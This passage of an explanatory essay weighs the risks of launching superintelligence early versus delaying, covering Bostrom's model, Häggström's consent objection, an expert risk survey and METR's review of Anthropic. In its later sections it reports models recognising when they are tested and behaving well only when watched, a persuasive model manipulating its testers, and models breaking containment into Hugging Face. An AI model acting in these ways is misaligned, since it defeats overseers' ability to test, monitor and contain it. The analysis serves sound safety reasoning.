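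Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They should develop the capability quickly, then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment, rather than launch immediately regardless of the risk. He expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers will then have the actual system to test.

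### Testing the surgery comparison

A heart patient decides for herself whether to have an operation, but launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once, including healthy people and those who had refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom's supporters might reply that people are confused about what they want, but Häggström considers that reply paternalistic.

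An average can also hide conflicts between people, as Bostrom recognises. Suppose that success would add 20 years to everybody's life. A woman with 5 years left would gain from a launch as long as the risk was below 80%, but a girl with 60 years left would gain only if it was below 25%. A launch with a 50% risk would raise the woman's life expectancy from 5 years to 12.5 and cut the girl's from 60 to 40. The girl has a strong complaint even if the launch raises the average.

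In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of disaster can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a plan that was certain to kill 97% of people at once and gave the rest 1,400 years each would be acceptable under his simple model, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Hardly anyone would compare that plan to surgery. The model treats certain death for most people as equivalent to a gamble shared by everyone, but the two are very different to anyone who cares how risks are spread.

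The 97% figure also assumes that the only choice is between launching now and never launching. A fairer comparison includes a safer launch later, as Bostrom's other models do. If the initial risk is 20% and safety research halves it every year, then by his basic formula the best time to launch is after about 2.6 years, when the risk has fallen to 3.4%.

But that formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which follows from an average of 40 remaining years only if everyone's risk of death stays constant. Most deaths happen in old age, and 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With that rate, the best delay in the same example is about 4.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 1%. Roughly, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

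Bostrom models only the interests of people already alive, leaving those of future generations for later work. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But it does show that delay can lead to a great many deaths, so anyone who favours a long delay should be able to say what it would achieve.

Whoever makes the decision may not weigh those lives as Bostrom does. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. A developer who expects fame and profit from being first has a further reason to deploy early.

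Bostrom's warnings about pauses support continuing to release weaker systems, which people can learn from while the harm is still bounded, but not releasing a system that might do irreversible damage just to see what happens. He advises studying such a system before deploying it fully. That study protects third parties only if containment holds, and containment failed when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Häggström adds that internal testing puts the testers at risk, since a sufficiently persuasive model might manipulate them.

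### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If practical countermeasures were taken, they still put the chance above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. They considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but thought developers and governments had the most responsibility for dealing with the risks.

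These figures are averages of what experts believe, and nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes. The survey's definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output and which society could recover from. The categories overlap, so adding the percentages together would count some disasters twice. The survey is good evidence that many experts take very large harms seriously, but it doesn't measure how likely they think irreversible harm is. For extinction, Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the risk from AI at roughly 3% this century.

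Evidence about actual systems is more reassuring for now. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology. METR based its judgment mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to safeguards or to training meant to align the models.

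So harm from these models may be limited largely because they aren't yet capable of worse, and their capabilities are growing quickly. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) quotes METR's November estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Meanwhile, Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests have become less reliable because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

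If a model's limited ability no longer limits the harm it can do, safeguards will have to, and several weak ones may offer less protection than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in a factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion, but a single fire could destroy them all. A developer might similarly rely on training, monitoring and a sandbox to contain a model. If the model can tell when it is being watched and behaves well only then, the developer may misjudge all three at once.
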